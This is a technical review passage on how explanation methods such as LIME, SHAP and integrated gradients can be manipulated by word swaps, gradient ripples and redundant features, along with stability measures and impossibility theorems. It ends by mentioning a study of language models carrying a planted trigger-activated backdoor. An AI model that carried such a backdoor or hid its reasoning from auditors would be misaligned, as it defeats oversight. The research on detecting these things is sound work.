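XAIFooler makes up to a fixed number of synonym swaps and measures how much the explanation changes. Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, instead set how much the explanation must change and search for the fewest swaps that achieve it. An explanation is more fragile if it takes fewer swaps to change it by that amount.

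Fewer swaps also do less damage to the text. In the headache example from *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (Burger, Walter and Le, 2024), it took one swap to bring the similarity below 60% and seven to bring it below 30%. After the seven swaps, "I have tried" had become "I ai strived".

XAIFooler considers one word at a time and never revisits a choice, so it can miss a smaller set of swaps. Burger and Walter tried a genetic algorithm, which keeps a group of edited texts, combines the best ones and makes further random changes. They used 20 texts from each of the two shorter data sets. On symptom descriptions, the genetic algorithm brought rank-biased overlap (with p = 0.5) below 30% for 45% of the texts, compared with 9% for the original search. These percentages are rough because there were so few texts. The genetic algorithm took about three and a half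 times as long as the original search.

With p = 0.5, the overlap is at least 0.69 if the top word keeps its place, because the two lists then share at least one word at every depth, and at most 0.5 if it doesn't. The texts that fall below any threshold between 0.5 and 0.69 are therefore the ones whose top word changed.

One text that passed this test was a patient's account of fever, vomiting and sore muscles. The genetic algorithm changed "really sick" to "truly sick", which hardly affects the meaning, and the overlap fell to 49.1%. The original search made a worse swap in the same text, changing "sweating a lot" to "sweating a batches". In a text about a patient with a rash, the original search changed "knees" to "hips", which alters the symptoms, while the genetic algorithm changed "covered" to "encompassed".

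### How the similarity measure changes the verdict

An attack's success rate depends heavily on how researchers compare the explanations from before and after the attack. In one example from Burger and colleagues, changing "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked" produced an explanation whose similarity to the original ranged from 0.10 to 0.90 across nine measures.

They then attacked DistilBERT on batches of 50 texts, using each measure both to guide the search and to judge the result. The table shows how often the similarity fell below 50%, and the success rates after they adjusted the measures to give partial credit when a synonym replaces the original word.

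| Measure | Tweets | Tweets, synonyms credited | Symptoms | Symptoms, synonyms credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 40% | 40% | 24% | 24% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 7% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Jaccard index | 88% | 0% | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 83% | 2% | 92% | 0% |
| Kendall's tau distance | 100% | 86% | 100% | 96% |

The Jaccard index is another name for intersection over union, and Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word has moved. A version of the Jaccard index that weights words by their LIME scores gave success rates of 0% on tweets and 2% on symptom descriptions. A researcher using the same model and the same kind of attack could therefore report that LIME is almost always or hardly ever fragile, depending on the measure.

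Burger and colleagues conclude that Kendall's tau is too sensitive for this purpose because it mostly detects LIME's own noise. The paper's formula may be part of the reason. It counts the positions at which the two lists differ, whereas the usual Kendall distance counts the pairs of words whose order has reversed. If the first of five words drops to last place, all five positions differ, so the paper's formula gives a similarity of 0. Only four of the ten pairs have reversed, so the usual version would give 0.6.

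The adjustment for synonyms is useful because the original measures treat a synonym as a complete mismatch. If an attacker replaces one word in a five-word explanation, the old and new lists share four of six distinct words, a Jaccard index of 0.67. Counting the new word as a 90% match raises the index to 0.82. But Burger and colleagues rescored attacks that had targeted the original measures, and attacks that target the adjusted ones might succeed more often. They also identified synonyms with word embeddings, which can rate words such as "knees" and "hips" as highly similar.

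The rates for rank-biased overlap with p = 0.5 did not change, which makes them the most convincing in the table. By this measure, the attack displaced the top word in 40% of tweets and 24% of symptom descriptions. Noise alone is unlikely to displace a top word that is as far ahead as "headaches" was, though it could when the leading words are close.

None of these later tests included long texts, where LIME is noisiest. Burger and colleagues estimated that attacking the film reviews would take about 125 days on one graphics processor.

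### Making LIME's sampling stable

Fixing the random seed makes LIME return the same explanation every time, but the explanation still depends on one arbitrary draw of copies. Another approach uses groups of similar training examples instead of random copies. *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that this second approach can approximate the model badly where there are few training examples.

S-LIME, the method of Zhou and colleagues, draws more copies when it needs them. LIME often selects features one at a time, so S-LIME tests at each step whether the leading candidate is ahead of the runner-up by more than chance would explain. If not, it estimates the required number of copies as

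n′ = n × (z required / z observed)²

where n is the current number and z is the lead divided by its standard error. If 1,000 copies give a lead of 1 standard error and the test requires 1.645, S-LIME needs about 2,700 copies. When two features matter equally, no number of copies will separate them, so Zhou and colleagues set an upper limit. In such a case, the explanation should report a tie.

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, trace much of LIME's instability on images to its distance weights. LIME divides an image into regions and makes copies with some regions hidden at random. With 20 regions and a width σ of 0.25, a copy with one hidden region gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a copy with half of them hidden gets about 10⁻⁷⁰. Almost all the copies therefore have a negligible effect, and the penalty that pulls the coefficients toward zero dominates the fit. Even with more than 2,000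 copies, the 20 highest-ranked regions from two runs had a Jaccard index of about 0.4.

GLIME builds the weights into the sampling by drawing nearby copies more often and counting every copy equally. Tan and colleagues report stable explanations with 200 to 400 copies. However, by their formula, GLIME hides each region only about once in nine million draws at a width of 0.25. Nearly every copy would then be the original image, so an explanation fitted to them would be stable but uninformative. At a width of 0.5, the Jaccard index was 0.60 with 128 copies and 0.77 with 1,024. A version that adds random noise to the image instead of hiding regions did better, at 0.88 and 0.91.

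Tan and colleagues also found GLIME more stable than LIME on 100 film reviews. But their account of the cause may not apply to ordinary LIME for text, where the usual weights fall far more slowly as words are removed than they do in that account. A copy missing half its words still gets meaningful weight. Burger, Chen and Le leave open what causes LIME's instability on text.

The problem has persisted despite these proposals. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) reports that LIME's stability was poor and depended strongly on the type of classifier.

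Nobody appears to have tested XAIFooler against a stabilised version of LIME. Less noise would make it easier to tell how much of a change the attack caused, but it would also give the attacker's search a clearer signal. Until then, an auditor can run ordinary LIME several times and publish the range of each word's score, so that readers do not mistake a difference within that range for a real one.

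## Mathematical reasons explanations can be moved

Two mathematical facts help explain the attacks that change integrated gradients scores. A model's gradients can change sharply while its output barely changes, and models that make the same predictions on real data can behave very differently on other inputs. Sampling noise cannot account for these attacks, because integrated gradients uses no random samples.

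### Steep slopes in a nearly flat output

As an illustration, take a made-up function with a small, steep ripple like the one in the two-word facade example:

f = x₁ + 0.01 · sin(1000x₂)

The second feature, x₂, adds or subtracts at most 0.01, so changing it can move the output by at most 0.02. But the slope with respect to x₂ is 10 · cos(1000x₂), which is +10 at x₂ = 0 and −10 at x₂ = 0.00314, while the slope with respect to x₁ is always 1. A gradient explanation therefore ranks the unimportant feature first at both points, and a shift of about 0.003 reverses the sign of x₂'s attribution even though the output is the same.

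Like the facade's ripple, this one has little effect on integrated gradients. With a baseline of zero, the absolute value of x₂'s score never exceeds 0.01.

Integrated gradients is less stable when features interact, as in min(x₁, x₂), where it gives all the credit to the smaller number. At (1, 1.01) the scores are (1, 0), and at (1.01, 1) they are (0, 1), although the output is 1 both times. The function's slopes jump where x₁ = x₂. ReLU networks have many such kinks, and a single ReLU unit can produce this one, since min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

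Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed how far an attacker can push this with images. They altered a picture of a dog almost imperceptibly until its explanation matched that of a picture of a cat. Their search minimised

‖h(x′) − target‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h is the explanation, g is the network's output, x is the original image and x′ is the altered one. The second term keeps the output nearly constant. They ran the attack on 100 images for each of six explanation methods, including integrated gradients. It closely reproduced the target explanations, every label stayed the same, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

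### The curvature bound

Dombrowski and colleagues also proved a limit on such attacks. For two inputs p and q that give the same output,

‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ λ · d(p, q) ≤ βC · d(p, q)

Here h is the gradient scaled to length 1. The inputs with this output form a surface. The length of the shortest path from p to q along this surface is d, and the surface's greatest curvature near p is λ. The constant C depends on the network's weights.

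The theorem covers networks of softplus units, which are smooth versions of ReLU units. The parameter β sets how sharply each unit bends. The theorem also requires that the gradient be bounded away from zero and that the nearby part of the surface be connected. As β grows, the softplus units approach ReLU units and the bound grows without limit.

In the ripple example, the two points are 0.003 apart in a straight line, but the path of constant output between them is about 0.020 long, because x₁ has to move by 0.01 and back to offset the ripple. The curvature reaches 10,000, so the theorem's upper bound on the change in the gradient is about 204. The actual change is 1.99. Two gradients of length 1 can never differ by more than 2, so the bound is correct here but gives no useful information.

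*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) later gave a simpler limit that doesn't require the output to stay exactly constant. Between two inputs, the ordinary gradient can change by at most H · L, where L is the length of any path between them and H is the largest size of the model's second derivatives, which measure how fast its slopes change. In the ripple example, H is 10,000 and L is 0.00314, so the limit is 31.4, and the gradient actually changes by 20.

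### Smoothing the network

Since the first bound shrinks as β decreases, the 2019 paper proposes computing the explanation on a smoothed copy of the network, which replaces the ReLU units with softplus units and sets β to around 1. The original network still makes the predictions. On attacked images, lowering β brought back the original explanation. An attacker who knew about the smoothing and targeted the smoothed explanation did considerably worse than one who targeted the ordinary explanation.

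For a single-layer network, smoothing gives the same result as averaging gradients over a certain kind of random noise, which is roughly what SmoothGrad does. Smoothing needs less computation because it takes one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad takes one for each noisy copy, usually 10 to 50. In the ripple example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 cuts the largest possible slope for x₂ from 10 to about 0.11.

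With smoothing, the explanation describes a different function from the one that makes the decisions. If a softplus unit with β = 1 replaces the ReLU unit in min(x₁, x₂), integrated gradients gives both features about 0.50 at (1, 1.01) and at (1.01, 1), so the attributions no longer jump between these points. But the smoothed function outputs about 0.31 at both points, while the original outputs 1.

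An owner who wants stable explanations can avoid this mismatch by training a smoother model, though this does not constrain a dishonest owner. The 2020 paper tested three ways to do this: keeping the weights small, using softplus units from the start, and penalising large second derivatives. Combining them worked best on a set of small colour photographs. The main tests added random noise to the images rather than searching for the most damaging change, so they are weaker evidence about deliberate attacks. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) takes the same approach and bounds the relative change in a gradient by a normalised measure of curvature.

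### Models that agree on all real data

Suppose that two features are always equal in real data, so x₁ = x₂ for everyone. The models f = x₁ and g = x₂ then never disagree in use. Their explanations do, as this illustration shows:

| | f = x₁ | g = x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients at (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| LIME at (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Counterfactual for a person at (0, 0), approval at 1 | Raise x₁ to 1 | Raise x₂ to 1 |

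Each of these explanations is correct about its own model. But an owner who doesn't want to be seen using x₁ can switch to g without changing any decisions. The owner can also mix the two models. For example, −99x₁ + 100x₂ makes the same decisions, and its scores at (1, 1) are −99 and 100. The scores must still add up to 1, because real people vary in the direction in which both features rise together. Classifiers built to fool LIME and the facades attached to language models exploit this kind of freedom.

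Anders and colleagues give the example of a bank whose model computes 0.9 · gender + 0.1 · income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women and income runs from 0 to 1. Gender has 90% of the total weight. The bank then adds taxes paid as a feature. If everyone pays 40% tax, 0.4 · income − taxes is always zero, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the model without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, which leaves gender with less than 0.1% of the total weight.

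An auditor could detect the manipulation in this version by adding up the scores of linked features. For a woman with an income of 0.5 who pays 0.2 in tax, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives −0.9 to gender, 200.05 to income and −200 to taxes (using the model's output before it becomes a probability). Income and taxes together contribute only 0.05, so gender decides the outcome.

The same trick corrupts her counterfactual explanation. Suppose the bank approves totals of at least 0, and hers is −0.85. If the search can change her taxes alone, it will find that she would be approved if she paid 0.00085 less, which is under half a percent of her tax bill. She cannot do this without also earning less. If the search has to respect the tax rule, she would need an income of 9 on a scale that ends at 1, so the only possible change that would get her approved is being a man.

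### The general theorem

The theorem of Anders and colleagues extends the example to curved data and complicated models. It assumes that real data lie on a smooth surface with d dimensions inside a space of D features, that d is much smaller than D, and that the model's slopes are bounded. After rescaling, all scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5. For any target explanation, there is then another model that makes identical predictions on all the data and whose explanation has a mean squared error of at most

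d / D

relative to the target.

Predictions on the data fix the slopes only in the d directions along the surface. In the other D − d directions, the new model can have exactly the slopes that the target requires. Each squared error in the d fixed directions is at most 1, so the average squared error over all D directions is at most d/D.

For pictures of clothing with D = 784 pixels, the paper approximates the data near each picture with d = 30 directions. If that is right, the error is at most d/D = 30/784, or about 0.04. For a table with seven unrelated features, d and D are both 7, so the bound is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

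The paper proves this for plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and one version of a method that passes scores backwards through the layers. It proves the result for integrated gradients only for logistic regression on flat data. The theorem shows that a suitable function exists, but not that anyone can train a network to match it.

Anders and colleagues retrained image networks so that every explanation, including those from integrated gradients, showed the number 42. Accuracy fell by at most 0.3 percentage points on digits and clothing and by up to 0.9 on colour photographs. The language-model facade had mostly failed against integrated gradients, perhaps because its training targeted plain gradients.

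### Projecting explanations onto the data

The same paper's remedy keeps only the part of a gradient that points along the data. When x₁ = x₂, the data lie on the diagonal. Projecting (1, 0) or (0, 1) onto it gives (0.5, 0.5), so f and g now get the same explanation. For the bank, both versions of the model get weights of about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes, so the bias is visible again.

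With real data, the software has to estimate the directions. For digits and clothing, it fitted a flat surface through each picture's nearest neighbours. Colour photographs were too far apart for this, so Anders and colleagues trained another network to learn the surface. The whole procedure took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. Attacks aimed directly at the projected explanations were much less successful. However, integrated gradients requires an approximation, because points on its path may lie off the data.

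Similar remedies exist for the other two methods. A counterfactual search restricted to x₁ = x₂ returns (1, 1) under both models. If LIME's altered copies all satisfy x₁ = x₂, its linear fit cannot separate the features' effects, and how it divides the weight between them depends on how the software chooses among equally good fits.

All of these remedies lose some information. If x₁ is race and x₂ is a perfect stand-in for it, a projected explanation cannot show which of them the model uses. An auditor may care about the distinction even though no decision depends on it.

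Ordinary retraining can also switch a model from f to g. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features are strongly linked, no ranking can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. If equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, one fixed ranking must be wrong for some of those models. The proof checker Lean has verified the argument. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. They propose averaging scores over about 25 models and reporting ties. For f and g, this would again give 0.5 each. The paper doesn't involve an attacker, but an owner could retrain repeatedly and keep the model with the most convenient ranking.

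### What the impossibility results cover

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what a user can infer from a feature's score about the model's output on nearby inputs, such as whether raising a feature with a positive score will raise the output.

Integrated gradients can give a feature the same score in two models that respond in opposite directions to a small change in it. Suppose one model with a single feature x outputs x, and another outputs 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. At x = 1 both output 1, and with a baseline of zero, the feature's score is 1 in both. Raising x slightly from there raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The scores match because they depend on the total change in output from the baseline, while the effect of a small change depends on the slope at x = 1.

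Their theorem applies to every attribution method with two properties. One is completeness. The other is linearity, which here means that if a model is a sum of separate one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both. Suppose a user applies some rule to the scores to decide whether the output rises or falls near the input. The theorem states that

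(worst-case accuracy on rising models) + (worst-case accuracy on falling models) ≤ 1

A rule that correctly identifies every falling model at least 80% of the time is therefore right at most 20% of the time on some rising models. Ignoring the scores and answering "falling" 80% of the time does equally well. The same limit applies to judging whether the output changes at all. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials that took scores near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the results.

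The theorem needs a baseline outside the neighbourhood in question and a class of models flexible enough to bend in between, which includes ordinary ReLU networks. It has several limits:

- It does not cover linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer.
- It does not cover plain gradients, which are reliable for small enough changes, or LIME.
- It does not cover counterfactual explanations, whose validity anyone can check with one query.
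- It concerns the worst case, so scores may still be informative about the models people actually train.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets to see how much the last limit matters. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. Their version of LIME drew its copies closer to the input than LIME's default for tables does, which should help with questions about small changes.

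They recommend querying the model directly. If the model has ten features and its output cannot change too fast, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect sensitivity to a small change more than 90% of the time, without false alarms.

Later papers sometimes overstate the result. Caraker and colleagues describe it as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but integrated gradients has both. Sarpong and Commey conclude from it that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. That does not follow, since two methods could give the same uninformative scores.

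A different theorem does include counterfactual explanations. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that no method whose explanations change only gradually from person to person can, for every model, point each person towards a better outcome within reach. Suppose a model approves values below −1 or above 1, and people can move by at most 1.2. Someone at −0.5 has to go down and someone at 0.5 has to go up. If the advice changes gradually between them, it must be zero for someone in between, who is then given no direction even though approval is within reach.

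Counterfactual explanations give useful advice, but that advice can switch suddenly as the input changes. Integrated gradients changes gradually when the model is smooth, so it must sometimes fail to give useful advice. This conflict disappears if the approved inputs form a convex region, one with no dents or gaps. In other cases, Fokkema and colleagues suggest offering people a set of options.

### Which results apply to text

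The bound H · L holds for word embeddings as well as pixels, provided that the model's second derivatives are bounded. But swapping a word moves the input in one large step, so smoothing gives a much weaker guarantee for text. If an image attack moves the input by 0.01 and a synonym's embedding lies at a distance of 1, the bound allows 100 times as much change for the synonym. However, a text attacker can only use actual words, and there may be none at the point where the slope reverses. The 2020 paper's formula for computing H from the weights covers fully connected networks, so it does not apply to BERT.

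The x₁ = x₂ example also applies to LIME, without any calculus. If "Hong" and "Kong" always occur together, a classifier that detects "Hong" gives the same output on every real text as one that detects "Kong". LIME deletes the words separately, so it gives the two classifiers different explanations.

A dishonest owner can manipulate gradients even more freely on text than on images. There are only finitely many texts of a given length, and each is an isolated point among the embeddings, so d is 0 in the theorem. Two smooth models could agree on every possible text, including nonsense, and still have completely different gradients. If the baseline is itself a text, such as a row of padding tokens, completeness fixes the sum of the integrated gradients but largely not how that sum is divided between words. LIME would give both models the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, because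 it queries only texts, and so would a counterfactual search that tries only texts.

The projection remedy in its original form also fails for isolated points. Real data do not vary in any direction at such a point, so projecting a gradient there would reduce it to zero. Anders and colleagues left language to future work.

Bilodeau and colleagues expect their theorem to hold for discrete features that take more than a few values, but a word that is either present or absent takes only two. With a single word and a baseline without it, completeness makes the score equal to the effect of deleting the word, so the score is fully informative. With several words, it may not be. If a model outputs 1 when two words are both present and 0 otherwise, a method that treats the words alike gives each a score of 0.5, although deleting either one lowers the output by 1.

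The theorem of Fokkema and colleagues requires a continuous line of possible inputs, which text does not have. Advice about wording can still switch abruptly, but the smallest possible edit is a whole word, so there is no gradual change to compare the switch with.

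## Whether the model or the explanation method is at fault

When a word swap changes an explanation but not the label, the explanation method may have made an error, or the model may have relied on different words to reach the same label. In the second case, an accurate explanation had to change. Researchers who run word-swap attacks usually blame the method. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues in response that researchers cannot use such attacks to distinguish between the two causes.

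The dispute concerns attributions. One query can check a counterfactual explanation, but not whether a word deserved a score of 0.4.

### Why a changed explanation may be correct

Suppose a model classifies a review as negative if it contains "tedious" or "flat", and ignores every other word. For "a tedious, flat film", LIME gives each of these two words a weight of 0.5 if it weights its perturbed copies of the review equally. An attacker then changes "tedious" to "wearisome". The output stays the same, but it now depends only on "flat", so LIME gives "flat" a weight of 1 and "wearisome" a weight of 0. Both explanations are accurate, yet a word-swap study would count the change as a successful attack.

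Ju and colleagues point out that keeping the predicted label unchanged is a weak requirement. With two possible labels, even a model that reasoned at random would give the same label half the time. The label can also stay the same while the model's confidence falls sharply, as in some of ExplainFooler's examples.

They then tested whether a trained model can switch to relying on different words without changing its label. They built the model in two parts so that they could see which words it used without an attribution method, because the reliability of those methods was the point in dispute. The first part selects about 20% of the words in a film-review sentence, and the second part chooses the label from those words alone.

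They adapted TextFooler to look for word swaps that kept the label but changed the selected words as much as possible, counting a synonym as the same word. With 10% of the words changed, 31.8% of the sentences had an altered version whose selection shared no words with the original one. With 20% changed, the figure was 50.5%.

This shows that the same label can come from entirely different words, but not how often that happens in an ordinary BERT classifier. The first part selects only a fifth of the words, about four in a 19-word sentence, so a small change in how it chooses can replace the whole selection, whereas BERT can use every word a little. Ju and colleagues also searched for the worst case and ran no random swaps for comparison.

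### The case for demanding stability

Inferring from word swaps that the explanation method is faulty requires assuming that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. The "tedious, flat" model violates this assumption. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) spelled out the assumption without endorsing it. Jacovi and Goldberg also warned against rejecting a method because of single counterexamples. Every explanation simplifies the model, so every method must fail somewhere, and they would rather measure how far a method can be trusted on a given task.

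*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives the best argument that explanations should be stable. People use an explanation to predict what the model will do in similar cases, and an explanation that holds at only one point cannot help them do that. In one example, an image network assigned a probability of 0.7308 to the correct breed of a dog in a photograph. After a nearly invisible change to the photograph, the probability was 0.7307, but the gradient explanation looked very different.

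They also asked whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not, and answered that it depends on the purpose. A developer looking for faults wants to see everything that influenced the output, including noise. Someone who wants to understand the model and the subject it describes needs an explanation that focuses on what the model uses consistently. They suggested that this kind of explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

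This is a strong reply to Ju and colleagues about usefulness. If a patient's risk score depends on "joint pain" in one phrasing and "winter" in another, a faithful explanation of either score is little help to the doctor with the next patient. But a method that hid the difference would also hide a defect in the model. An auditor would want to know that the words the model relies on change with the phrasing, and could find out by running the explanation method on several paraphrases of the same text.

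In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) divide the relative change in an explanation by the relative change in the network's internal representation, the numbers it computes between input and output. This is meant to be fairer than dividing by the change in the input, since an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. If an edit changes the input by 1%, the representation by 15% and the explanation by 30%, the explanation looks very unstable relative to the input, with a ratio of 30, but much less so relative to the representation, with a ratio of 2.

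On three tabular data sets, none of the tested methods was completely stable, and smoothed gradients did best. However, a method that always gave the same explanation would get a perfect stability score.

Newer work still uses the simpler standard. The stability score in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) falls whenever small random noise in the input changes the explanation, whether or not the model's reasoning also changes.

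### Adding noise after the model has answered

Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to separate the two causes by experiment. They added random noise in one of two places:

- **Word embeddings.** The noise passes through the model before it reaches the explanation method, so either could cause a change in the explanation.
- **Output probabilities.** The noise bypasses the model, so only the explanation method could be responsible.

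The researchers tested LIME and two methods for estimating Shapley values, the quantities SHAP is based on. The models were BERT and two older kinds of neural network, and the four data sets contained film reviews, news and questions. They chose the amounts of noise so that both kinds of noise lowered accuracy about equally, then compared explanations by rank correlation and by overlap in the top five words.

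The explanations changed more as the noise in the embeddings increased, but increasing the noise in the output probabilities had no visible effect. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model is probably the main source of fragile explanations.

That conclusion does not follow, because output noise is a very mild test of a linear fit, which averages most of it out. If LIME uses 200 copies and half of them contain a given word, the word's weight is roughly the average output of those 100 copies minus the average output of the other 100. If each output has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the error in the weight is about 0.14. With LIME's default of 5,000 copies, it would be about 0.03. But a synonym swap can shift the outputs of all the copies that contain the word in the same direction, and averaging does not remove that shift.

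Averaging cannot fully explain the result either. Tang and colleagues used 200 copies, but their strongest noise had a standard deviation of 1, the full range of a probability. Even with 200 copies, noise that strong should have made two words with weights of 0.05 and 0.03 swap ranks in about 46% of cases, enough to scramble the lower part of most rankings.

A possible explanation is that every copy received the same noise. The paper does not state whether new noise was drawn for each one. After adding noise, the experiment rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the noise is 0.1 for "positive" and 0.3 for "negative", a probability P of "positive" becomes (P + 0.1)/1.4. Applying this formula to every copy divides every word's weight by 1.4 and leaves the ranking unchanged. With the same noise for every copy, the experiment would have found perfect stability whatever the quality of the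 explanation method.

They also simulated LIME's calculations to see how much the linear fit magnifies errors. The usual measure is the condition number, an upper bound on the ratio of the relative error in the weights to the relative error in the outputs. For texts of 20 words and 200 copies, it was between 5 and 7 in all 500 simulations, well below 30, which they treat as a warning sign. For texts of up to 40 words, it was mostly below 13. But their long film reviews averaged 268 words, and 200 copies are too few to determine that many weights without some further restriction.

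The test would have two other gaps even if every copy had received fresh noise. LIME may mislead because it queries the model on texts with missing words, and output noise leaves those texts unchanged. The two-rule classifiers that hid racial bias from LIME would probably pass this test, since LIME would keep describing the harmless rule. The design also cannot test integrated gradients, because that method depends on the model's gradients and adding a random number to an output does not change them.

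Other evidence supports part of the conclusion. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP explanations were stable across neighbouring inputs for a linear classifier but varied considerably for a small neural network. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for SHAP and several other methods, smoother models guarantee more stable explanations.

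For text, *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma, 2024) compared seven kinds of edit on five language models. Synonyms had little effect on either accuracy or explanations, while replacing words with a mask token greatly affected both, as one would expect if explanations change when the model's behaviour does. Integrated gradients was the most stable of four gradient methods on the smaller models. However, only about 16% to 18% of the words had usable synonyms, and the study did not search for the most damaging ones.

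### Models that differ only in their starting weights

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) changed the model instead of the text. They trained pairs of classifiers from the same pre-trained language model, with the same data and settings, and varied only the random starting weights of the final layers. Across four data sets and four language models, the two classifiers in a pair agreed on 88% to 98% of labels.

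They then used the Jaccard index to compare the top-scoring quarter of the words in texts that both classifiers labelled the same way. Random lists would overlap by about 14% on this index. They also compared each trained classifier with one whose final layers still had random weights.

| Method | Overlap between two trained classifiers | Overlap between trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 68% | 69% |
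| Smoothed gradients | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

For one film review that both classifiers labelled positive, the first explanation listed "substance", "rather" and "coloring" among the top words, and the second listed "heart" and "suspense". The lists shared only two of ten distinct words.

The differences between trained classifiers are weak evidence against the methods. Two models can assign the same labels while relying on different features, as in the earlier case where x₁ always equals x₂. Zafar and colleagues suggest that one cause is redundancy, since reviews often contain several words that point to the same label. Integrated gradients must give two models identical scores only when their outputs are identical for every possible input, and the outputs of these classifiers were not.

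The comparison with untrained classifiers is more troubling for gradient methods. Integrated gradients picked out nearly as many of the same words when the final layers had not learned the task as when they had. Some overlap is legitimate because the classifiers shared a language model, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since SHAP separated trained from untrained classifiers much better. Zafar and colleagues also reduced each word's vector of gradient scores to its length, which discards whether the word counted for or against the label.

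Later studies made explanations agree more often. *More Than Words* (2021) scored whole sentences, and two such classifiers had the same top quarter of sentences in 53% of cases. But a text has far fewer sentences than words, so the lists are also more likely to match by chance. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compared ten BERT models with different starting weights and found that a method designed for transformers gave more consistent explanations than gradient methods. This consistency is an advantage only if the ten models relied on the same words.

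### Tests with planted reasoning

Researchers can judge an explanation directly if they know what the model relies on. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) arranged this by inserting new marker tokens into copies of real texts and making the markers determine the label. In the simplest version, one marker means "positive" and another means "negative". In a harder version, the marker counts only if a second token is also present, and in a third, the order of two markers determines the label.

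A network may not use a pattern planted in the data, as *AttributionLab* (2023) points out. To check for this, Bastings and colleagues tested their models on texts whose labels depended only on the planted markers. Models trained with the markers were right at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 50% for models trained without them.

The table shows the fraction of marker tokens that BERT's explanations ranked at the top. A value of 1 means that every explanation ranked all of its marker tokens at the top.

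| Method | One marker, film-review sentences | Marker in context | Ordered pair | Range over three data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients, by length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.87–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.47–0.99 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.29–0.59 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.14–0.79 |

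The explanation method, or at least its settings, is at fault for these failures, because the model demonstrably used the markers and there was no attack. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 hardly helped. Sinha and colleagues used a padding baseline when they attacked integrated gradients, so some of the explanations they changed may have been poor before the attack. However, they used different models from Bastings and colleagues, whose results each come from a single training run.

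No method was best in every case. On an LSTM, integrated gradients with a zero baseline scored between 0.67 and 1.00, while plain gradients scored as low as 0.37.

Explanations can also be checked against a known answer if the model is simple enough. In a logistic regression, the log-odds of a label are a sum with one term per feature. Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, compared LIME's explanations with those terms on 20 tabular data sets. The average rank correlation was 0.50, and for individual data sets it ranged from 0.05 to 0.81. LIME was also much less stable than SHAP, even though logistic regression is a very smooth model.

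The terms are a questionable ground truth because they depend on which value of each feature counts as zero. An average income contributes nothing if zero is set at the average, but it does contribute if zero is set at the lowest income, even when the models using these two scales make identical predictions. Setting zero at the lowest value cut LIME's correlation from 0.50 to 0.15.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) avoids some of this difficulty by comparing overall rankings of features. It applied LIME to a heart-disease screening model whose feature importances are known exactly. The Kendall correlation between LIME's ranking and the true one levelled off at about 0.63, and more samples did not raise it. LIME's top ten features had a Jaccard index of 0.45 with the true top ten, or about six correct features out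 of ten. SHAP's correlation reached 0.87 with 500 samples. Sampling noise and an unstable model therefore cannot account for all of LIME's errors.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) points to a similar problem with gradients in larger language models. It studied models with a planted backdoor that makes them answer in French when a trigger appears. In late layers, an internal feature could get a high gradient score because it helped produce the French words, even though changing it did not control the backdoor. The paper scored internal features rather than words in the prompt, so it bears only indirectly on integrated gradients and LIME.

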